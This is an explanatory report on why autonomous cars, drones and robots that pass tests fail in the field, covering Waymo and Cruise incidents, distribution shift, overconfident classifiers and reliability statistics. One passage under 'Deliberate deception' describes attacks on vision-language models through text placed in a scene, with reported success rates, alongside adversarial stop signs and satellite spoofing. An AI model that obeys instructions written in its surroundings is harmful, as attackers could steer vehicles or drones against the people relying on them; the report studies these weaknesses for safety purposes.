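A driverless car may not recognise the scene. In April 2026, six Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. Waymo reported the events to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

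A car can also recognise the scene and still do the wrong thing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross. They slowed down but did not always stop. The fault was in the cars' response, so better detection would not have helped.

An autonomous car's usual fallback is to stop, but it may stop in a place where that does harm. During a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in California in August 2025, police were having drivers reverse off the freeway, which a Waymo car could not do. A remote worker called 911, and an officer spent about half an hour moving the car, according to Machine Herald (2026), an automated digest that credits TechCrunch.

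Finally, many cars can fail at once. An officer can deal with one stranded car, but a few dozen can close a district, as happened in San Francisco just before Christmas 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though the number on the road at the time is not public.

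Waymo had prepared its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in order of arrival, as American drivers are supposed to do. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's account of the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was young. They had worked in smaller outages.

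This time, many cars reached dark traffic signals at once, and the spike in queries created a backlog. The cars stood still while they waited for answers. Fortune describes some stopped at the junction with hazard lights blinking and others stopped in the middle of it. Tyler Cervini, who was trying to get to the airport, counted five at the lights outside his flat, and his Uber driver had to swerve between them. Police were already directing traffic by hand at major crossings, and the city was asking residents to stay at home.

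Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles and called the company's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Tow-truck operators said they were hauling Waymos away for hours. Rides resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Waymo stresses that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. That is good evidence that the cars could recognise a dead traffic light and usually respond correctly. It doesn't show how well the fleet performed overall, because the company did not say how many crossings went wrong or how long the cars waited. If 1% of 7,000 crossings had ended with a stuck car, 70 junctions or lanes would have been blocked.

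The cause is also in some doubt. The blackout disrupted mobile networks, and several outside experts told Axios they suspected that the cars had lost contact with the remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog. Both may have happened, since a weak connection would lengthen the wait for an answer. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended rides as soon as its cars began to have trouble.

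His diagnosis fits Waymo's own account. Each query made sense for the car that sent it. The cars failed together because they all depended on the same group of people, and Waymo was still using a rule from when its fleet was small.

Waymo responded with an update that tells its cars about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures. The update should reduce the number of queries, but it does so by removing some human checks, and it applies only to power cuts. An earthquake would put the lights out and might also leave rubble and people in the road. This worried Koopman, who called the blackout "a shot across the bow" in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. He and Cummings wanted operators to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain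 size. Cummings also asked for rules requiring backup remote staff. California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the incident.

### Blocked ambulances and the letter of July 2026

First responders continued to complain about Waymo cars after the blackout. At a private meeting with NHTSA, officials from San Francisco and Austin said the cars were freezing at incidents and delaying crews. San Francisco's officials described "backsliding" after earlier improvement, and the city's fire chief said the cars were now frequently blocking fire stations, according to AI Directory's summary of a WIRED report.

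The cases vary in how much harm they did. Early in 2026, a Waymo picking up a passenger in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to a nearby mass shooting (Axios, 2026). Austin's ambulance service said that the delay affected no patients and that responders arrived within about 57 seconds, according to Machine Herald. In Atlanta in February, a Waymo drove into an active crime scene, and a first responder had to disengage it. In late May, another partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building in Dallas. Local media covered the case, and Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentions it.

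On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all US developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). He called this a "functional insufficiency", safety engineers' term for a hazard that arises because the machine as designed cannot handle the situation, even though nothing is broken. He also rejected the common excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Morrison named no company or particular incident, and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month at which they would present solutions.

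Crews arriving at an emergency are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", Morrison said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). This is a fair objection to one of Waymo's main answers, training first responders. The company had trained 25,000 by December 2025 and more than 35,000 by the time of the WIRED report reposted in askhoma's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. Training shortens the delay once a car is stuck, but a firefighter still has to leave the fire to move it.

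Waymo declined to comment to Axios about the letter. The only other sign of a response is in a weak source, a machine-written article from Live in the Future. *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week* attributes that figure to a Waymo spokesperson and says it covers California alone. If the figure is right, the company and the fire chiefs may both be describing the cars accurately, since even a low failure rate of one in 10,000 encounters would produce about five incidents a week in the state. Waymo's crash statistics don't settle the question because they don't count ambulances stuck behind stationary cars.

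The letter had few immediate consequences. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the interference, though it often does for similar problems, and it was unclear what penalty a company might face, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. There seems to be no public account of what the developers proposed at their meetings. Morrison did say that NHTSA would develop a list of "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, and that it aimed to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, the agency was removing other requirements. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists proposed changes to the standards for brakes, wipers and mirrors among the agency's achievements.

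### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, and on an undivided road this applies in both directions. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a stopped bus. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that there had been other such cases. Austin's school district documented 19 others.

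According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars recognised the buses and stopped, or began to. But Waymo had also programmed them not to hold up "priority vehicles", a group that includes school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. With the new software, a waiting car sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the path while the stop arm was still out, which endangered children.

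Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 police citations linked to the behaviour but no collisions. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was still crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it would.

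The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin met a bus that was loading children. It stopped before any other vehicle did and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal crash investigators, adds that six vehicles passed the bus, including five ordinary passenger vehicles. Correcting the Waymo's yielding rule could not have prevented this case, because the car had already stopped and drove on after the agent's wrong answer.

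On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" to find out whether the 2025 remedy was adequate. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March.

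Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, but the period afterwards included most of a school year, so incidents could have increased even if each bus encounter had become safer. NHTSA's total would help, but it is hidden in the public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Violations can also go uncited, because a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act. The useful figure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped bus, before and after the update, but nobody has published it.

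### Freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. After the Phoenix events of April 2026, it restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo gave two causes in its recall report, which could occur together: some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard. A car avoiding a hazard in its own lane can treat a coned-off lane as free space.

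Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 systems. New software was meant to recognise construction better, give it a higher priority than other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in a work zone. Waymo's report says the return to freeways began on 25 June, while *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) dates the gradual return of rides to late July. The earlier date may refer to driving without paying passengers.

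On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing all lanes to protect something ahead, a procedure called a "traffic break". Video of the attempt spread widely. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere the same day, a spokesperson confirmed (ABC News, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

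The November incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The DMV has described where the cars went but has not given a technical cause, so it is not clear whether the summer's update missed a kind of closure or the cars again recognised the cones and drove through them. Five cars made the same mistake in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three near Burlingame. They were running the same software and met similar closures, and there was no backlog of requests to remote staff to explain the errors. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. It does not apply to city streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week.

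### The Cruise crash of 2023

The most serious case involved Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car. The car therefore began to pull over, as it should after a minor side impact, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour before it stopped again. She survived with severe injuries.

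Pulling over is a standard fallback, and Waymo gave its cars the same instruction during the blackout. In this case it caused much of the harm. The car misclassified the situation, then made a move that would have been sensible if the classification had been correct. If it had stayed where it was, it would have blocked the street, but the woman would not have been dragged and firefighters could have reached her sooner.

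Cruise's handling of the facts hurt the company more than the crash did. The day after the crash, staff met regulators and tried to play them the full video over a poor connection. Nobody mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew of it, according to an inquiry Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The inquiry blamed bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and did not find a plan to deceive. Cruise's written crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying among other things that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars.

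Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to California's utilities commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. These penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into the company. Losing its permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

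## Why do machines that pass their tests fail in the field?

Few of the failures described so far involved a broken part. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman had working brakes and motors, and the Waymo cars that entered flooded lanes had detected the water. A test measures how often a machine succeeds in the situations its testers chose, so the result applies to the field only to the extent that the field resembles those situations.

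Averages can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a search drone finds 89% of people in clear air and 39% in smoke, and 5% of its test pictures show smoke. Its overall score is 86.5%, which would badly mislead a fire brigade that plans to fly it only over fires.

### Distribution shift

A detector learns whatever features separate the labels in its training pictures, which may not be the features a person would use. If every tank in those pictures has a clean outline, the detector may rely on the outline and ignore the gun and tracks. It then fails when branches break up the outline. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives a search-and-rescue drone as an example of a machine that can have this problem.

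In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 kinds of uncamouflaged military vehicle. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles, but only 56.8 on real photographs of camouflaged ones. The score reflects both how well the detector labelled the vehicles and how accurately it drew boxes around them. Branches and other foliage lowered the score most.

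Most of the vehicles were still plainly visible in close-up, so the detector mainly had trouble telling similar types apart. That matters a great deal to an army whose own howitzers look like the enemy's. A drone filming a small, distant vehicle captures less detail, so its detector might do worse.

The same software's accuracy can also vary widely within one war. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a vehicle classifier on 289 images cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The paper attributes the differences to video quality. An army that had tested the classifier only on the first and third videos would not have expected such low accuracy on the second.

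Robot arms take similar shortcuts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models in a simulation where an arm moves household objects on instruction. One model, π₀, succeeded 94% of the time in the standard test, but only 16% when the researchers moved the camera and 7% when the arm started in a different pose. When they changed the instructions, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero and the arms tended to carry out the original task. The models had linked scenes to movements and largely ignored the words. The standard test rarely exposes this because its scenes and instructions match the training data.

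### Why a high score can mean little

Many classifiers calculate confidence with a formula called softmax. If zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i, its confidence in that label is pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum covers every label the network has learned. The confidences therefore add up to one, even if none of the labels is right.

Suppose a network has learned only "tank", "truck" and "bus", and gives a tractor raw scores of 1, 6 and 0. Its confidence in "truck" is 403 / (3 + 403 + 1), or 99%. This means only that the tractor resembles a truck far more than it resembles a tank or a bus.

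*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common type of network almost always becomes extremely confident on inputs far enough from its training data. The network's raw scores are piecewise linear, so far from the data the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing, and softmax pushes the confidence towards 100%. Pixel values have limits, so the proof doesn't show how often a real photograph of a strange object will cause the problem.

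In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained a classifier to recognize 50 types of aircraft from photographs, then tested it on those types and 50 others. A stronger image-processing network raised the share of known aircraft that the classifier accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it made errors on unfamiliar aircraft worse. Of the unfamiliar aircraft to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 90%, it accepted 48% as a known type with the old network and 87% with the new one.

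The test was deliberately hard because the unknown aircraft closely resembled the known ones. It is still realistic for a weapon, which may have to distinguish an ambulance from an army truck built on the same chassis.

Many detectors score each label separately, so they can give a strange object low scores for every label and may then miss it altogether. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) describes both outcomes for driverless cars that encounter something that isn't on their list of labels, such as a dead animal on the road.

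Engineers can recalibrate a model so that its confidence scores match how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found robot models systematically overconfident about some dimensions of their movements and underconfident about others, and proposes correcting each dimension separately. But recalibration doesn't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detections less accurate. *VLAConf* (2026) found signs that a robot model called π₀.₅ had a few very confident failures under changed lighting, even after recalibration for those conditions.

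### Smoke, darkness and lost signals

Camouflage leaves the vehicle in the image, but smoke and darkness can remove the information a detector needs. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a study from a high school, added simulated disaster conditions to photographs from search drones. It tested three detectors of very different designs and kept each one's confidence threshold fixed, as a rescue crew would during a flight. The table gives the detectors' results at the strongest setting of each condition, on 862 pictures containing 1,097 people.

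| Condition | Share of people found by the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% |
| Rain | 78–86% |
| Glare from water | 63–67% |
| Motion blur | 33–48% |
| Smoke | 30–39% |
| Dust | 5–16% |
| Low light | 0% |

The low-light setting left about 1/22 of the original light, which the researchers compare to a dim dusk. As a check, they ran one detector on 300 real night-time drone pictures, and it found 2 of 759 people. Those pictures show city streets, but the detector was trained on people lying or walking in open country, so darkness was not the only difference. The simulated conditions were also tested one at a time and don't correspond to smoke or dust measured at any real disaster. A thermal camera, like the one on the forest search drone described earlier, would avoid the problem of darkness.

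These failures are hard to notice. Poor conditions produced empty frames, which look the same to an operator whether nobody is there or the detector has missed someone. When a detector did find somebody, its box usually stayed on the person, so strange-looking results were rare. Glare, however, raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655, which an operator would certainly notice.

Fog affects defences against drones in a similar way. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a detector on video of flying drones with ten levels of simulated fog. The detector's score fell by 96% from clear sky to the thickest fog, and most of the fall came in light to moderate fog. The simulation may exaggerate the drop because it makes fog thickest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones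 were. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) also found that fog mainly caused missed drones rather than false detections.

A machine can also lose track of its position. Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate where it is by adding up its own measured movements, but small errors accumulate. If its accelerometer has a constant error b, the position error after time t is ½bt². An error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the estimate wrong by 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Matching the camera's view to stored pictures of the ground can correct the drift, unless snow, floods or shelling have changed the ground too much.

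Robots can also fail when signals inside them arrive late or not at all. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models in 93,800 simulated trials with 22 kinds of disturbance. On average, the models kept 33% of their normal success rate when an object blocked part of the camera's view, 48% when commands reached the arm late, and 70% when some commands never arrived. Delayed commands lowered every model's success rate more than lost ones did, perhaps because the arm carries out a movement that no longer suits the scene. At the strongest setting, losing the sensors that measure the arm's position reduced three models to 7% or less of their normal success rate but barely affected the other four.

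### When the design is the hazard

Carmakers use ISO 26262 to address dangers caused by faults, such as a failed sensor or a short circuit. They use ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on "safety of the intended functionality", for dangers that arise when nothing has broken, such as the functional insufficiencies in NHTSA's letter.

A car can behave dangerously because nobody specified what it should do in some situation, or because a sensor or program isn't good enough for that situation. Low sun or an unusual junction can trigger such a failure. ISO 21448 asks engineers to sort situations by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then make the known hazards safer and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Passing a test is therefore little evidence of safety against hazards that nobody has thought of. For that reason, Cummings warns against testing AI weapons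 only in simulation.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. According to federal investigators, its software kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and each change discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. The designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had also made the software delay hard braking by one second to avoid stopping for false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to catch such errors, was looking at her phone.

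In other cases, the machine pursues the wrong objective. A planner typically scores each possible movement with a weighted sum, such as w₁ × delay + w₂ × collision risk + w₃ × obstruction, and picks the movement with the lowest score. Engineers set the weights w according to how much they think each thing matters. If they set the weight on obstruction too high, a car may leave a place where it ought to wait. Waymo hasn't published its formula, but its robotaxis did something like this when they drove past stopped school buses to get out of their way.

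ISO 21448 is less useful for weapons. It assumes that a vehicle is safe if it performs its intended function well enough, but the intended function of the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was to blow up gas tanks at a petrol station. The standard also leaves deliberate attacks on the vehicle to other standards.

### Many machines, one mistake

Sending more machines protects well against independent errors. Suppose three drones search a field and each misses 10% of the people in it. If their misses are independent, all three will miss a given person once in 1,000 cases. If they run the same model and fly at the same height in the same light, all three may miss that person nearly one time in ten.

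Buying machines from different makers helps less than one might expect. Vinaykumar and Kamasani's three detectors differed in internal design, but all were trained on clear daylight pictures and none detected anyone at the darkest setting.

A security flaw can spread through a fleet in the same way. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes a weakness in the wireless set-up of five robot models from the Chinese maker Unitree. An attacker within radio range could take control of one robot and use it to infect others nearby. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, but independent researchers found the flaw, so the evidence doesn't depend on the company's word.

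Machines can also cause trouble together when each is working correctly. In August 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park honked at one another early in the morning. Waymo had programmed them to honk when another vehicle reversed too close, which is useful in traffic but not where many Waymos are parked together. The company changed the software after neighbours complained. More serious examples include Ukrainian jammers that cut off Ukrainian drones, and the queue of requests to remote staff during the San Francisco blackout.

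Perlo and colleagues suggest that a swarm of robots could get jammed and run people over while trying to free itself. The case is hypothetical, and few measurements of such interactions have been published. Tests of a single machine can't reveal this hazard because it exists only when several are present.

### Deliberate deception

An opponent can look for situations where a machine fails and then create them. Decoys are the oldest method, and they fool people as well as software. In 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

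Software can also make mistakes that no person would. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues altered a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The image classifier they were testing misread the sign in 84.8% of the video frames, although people could still recognise it. They tested the classifier by itself, whereas a complete car may also have several sensors and a map that includes the stop sign.

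Much of this research shows that gap between laboratory and field. The survey by Li and colleagues lists 29 attacks on machine vision, 20 of which assume that the attacker has full access to the model. A vandal is unlikely to have that access, but an army could quite plausibly get it by recovering an enemy drone with readable software.

False signals can make a machine miscalculate its position. In 2012, a team from the University of Texas used counterfeit satellite signals to make a small hovering drone descend until a safety pilot took over. The following year, the same group steered a yacht off course in the Mediterranean without setting off an alarm. Unlike a jammed receiver, which has no position to report, a receiver that accepts false signals reports a wrong position with no sign of an error.

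A newer weakness of models that read language is that they may take text in a scene as an instruction. A detector that outputs only boxes and labels can misread a sign, but it cannot follow instructions written on it. Recorded Future describes tests in which text in the scene influenced driving, drone landing and tracking without any change to the machine's software. *CHAI*, a 2025 study by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, reported success rates of up to 95.5% against a model that tracks objects from a drone, 81.8% against a driving model and 68.1% against a drone choosing a place to land. These are the highest rates from tests the researchers set up themselves, so they do not show how often a stranger's sign would work on a commercial vehicle.

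### What more data can repair

More data helps most with distribution shift, and some of it can be synthetic. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to their training pictures. The detector's score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44% of the loss, and its score on uncamouflaged vehicles did not fall. Covering parts of the vehicles with black bars instead raised the score to 62.6, so much of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, regardless of what hid them.

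Variety in training data seems to matter more than volume. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) summarises earlier work in which robots' success in new places rose predictably with the number of different settings and objects they trained on, while more demonstrations in the same setting helped much less.

Training on simulated conditions doesn't always improve performance in real ones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on moderately darkened pictures. At the darkest simulated setting, the retrained detectors found between 6% and 19% of people, where before they had found none. The only one tested on the real night pictures found four of the 759 people, up from two. One of the three detectors also got noticeably worse in 17 of 24 other conditions. The fog study had a better result, with large gains in fog and a 9% loss in clear weather, but its test fog came from the same simulation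 as its training fog.

More training data can't recover light that never reached the sensor, restore a jammed radio link, or correct the wrong priorities that engineers put into the planner. It may make shared errors rarer, but the remaining ones will still affect the whole fleet at once. An enemy chooses his disguise after the training is over, so new data prepares the machine mainly for tricks that enemies have already used.

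### Do larger models generalise better?

Robot developers argue that much of this brittleness will disappear with larger models, as it did in language models. Generalist AI, an American start-up, claims in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that robots improve predictably with more data and computing power. It expects each new generation of its models to master harder tasks, and makes the same argument for GEN-1. Physical Intelligence, another American company, reports in *π0.7* (2026) that its model can carry out tasks missing from its training data, and that the model folded laundry with a new kind of robot without any laundry data for that robot.

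Public evidence supports the general trend. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of video people filmed from their own point of view. Robots' success rates rose roughly logarithmically with the hours of video, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. If that continues, going from 50,000 to 500,000 hours should help about as much as going from 5,000 to 50,000 did, but it would take ten times as much additional data.

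The type of data mattered too. After further training on robots, one of these models succeeded in 92% of trials in tidy simulated scenes but only 69% in randomised ones. A version that had learned from both people and robots scored 93% and 85% respectively, so the gap shrank from 23 points to 8.

Newer models have also improved on old weaknesses. In the tests by Fei and colleagues, changed lighting lowered π₀'s score by 14.6 points. Its successor, π₀.₅, lost only 0.8 points on the same benchmark, according to *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

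But progress is uneven. Although new lighting or backgrounds hardly affected the model introduced in *Decoupling the Declarative*, moving the camera cut its success rate to 9.8%. Physical Intelligence presented π₀.₅ as a model that generalises to entirely new environments, but in Chen and colleagues' tests, disturbances cut its success rate from 97% to 63%. That was still the best result of the seven models. The others fell from 79–96% under normal conditions to 40–60%.

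Some of the brittleness may be fairly easy to remove. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) attributes most of the performance lost when images change to the part of the model that represents space, and reports large gains from adjusting a small number of settings with a single example. Results on a real robot were more mixed. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a robot whose camera was in an unfamiliar position put headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. A better training method raised this to 14, and succeeded in all 30 attempts at a simpler task with a laptop lid.

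The critics' tests do not cover the newest models. Chen and colleagues did not test π₀.₇, and Physical Intelligence began offering newer models in October 2026. Radical Ventures, an investor in Generalist, says the company has also released a successor to GEN-1. These models may well do better, but the developers' results come mostly from tests they designed themselves.

Physical Intelligence says that one of its models packed orders at a customer's warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people had to help for about 17 minutes in eight hours. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, where a stuck robot can wait for help, but a drone on its final approach can't wait. According to The Robot Report, Generalist says that some tasks need a success rate above 99% before a robot is useful.

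None of these results comes from a fire, a flood or a battle, and data from such places will be hard to get. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world movement, explains that movement data usually comes from people steering robots by hand, so most of it covers a narrow range of places and tasks. Recording people's movements without a robot widens the range, but it would still be hard to record thousands of hours of work in a burning stairwell.

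## How can anyone tell whether such a machine is reliable enough?

Serious failures are rare, so a short run of trials without one proves little. Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

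By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence. A car that failed at 1% of junctions would fail several times a day. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

### Road deaths and the 275 million miles

American drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, so showing that a driverless car is no worse takes a very long test. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates the number of miles that must be driven without a death as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence required and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. For the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring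 a death rate like that to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost RAND's distance, but RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes. City Journal found Waymo roughly level with New York's drivers on fatal crashes, but warned that the data were too sparse to support much of a conclusion. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman said the company would need about a billion miles. At the human rate, there would be about 11 deaths in a billion miles, so five or fewer would be hard to attribute to chance. Waymo also says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately.

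### What an update does to the evidence

The 3/n rule holds only if every trial tests the same machine in the same conditions. A software update changes the machine. For example, no number of miles driven before Waymo's August 2025 release could have ruled out the school-bus fault that the release introduced.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but the combined record is much weaker evidence about the safety of a new release.

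After an update, engineers don't have to discard all the evidence from earlier driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety specialists, recommends asking how much that driving adds to the confidence that careful design already justified. Most of the evidence still counts if the update changes only the passenger's screen, but much less of it does if engineers have retrained the network that recognises pedestrians, because retraining can change how the network responds to almost any scene.

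A new setting weakens the evidence in the same way, because conditions there differ from those in the tests (distribution shift). An army that wants to show a failure rate below 1% in each of ten combinations of terrain and weather needs 300 trials without a failure in each, or 3,000 in all.

### When half the alarms are wrong

Even a well-measured error rate can mislead if what the machine is looking for is rare. Suppose a detector scans 10,000 people, of whom 1% are combatants, and is right 99% of the time on each group. It flags 99 of the 100 combatants. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half its alarms are wrong.

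The share of alarms that are correct is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)), where b is the share of combatants in the crowd, s the share of combatants flagged and f the share of civilians flagged. If half the people were combatants, the same detector's alarms would be right 99% of the time. Testing it on equal numbers of combatants and civilians would therefore greatly overstate how reliable its alarms are when combatants are rare. The Patriot batteries in Iraq had the same problem, because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

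For only one alarm in 100 to be wrong, the detector could flag no more than one of the 9,900 civilians, an error rate of about 0.01%. By the 3/n rule, testers would have to show it about 30,000 civilians without a false alarm to establish that rate. Those civilians would have to include the people it is most likely to get wrong, such as a farmer carrying a long tool. A search drone's alarms can be wrong just as often, but a false alarm delays a crew by only a few minutes.

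### Driverless cars against human drivers

Driverless taxis have by far the best public record of any of these machines. Waymo publishes the following comparison, which covers its 271.3 million miles.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
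| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo (or in the human driver's own car) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had about three of the most serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% rarer than with human drivers, those that injured cyclists 86% rarer, and those that injured motorcyclists 82% rarer. Waymo counts every such crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

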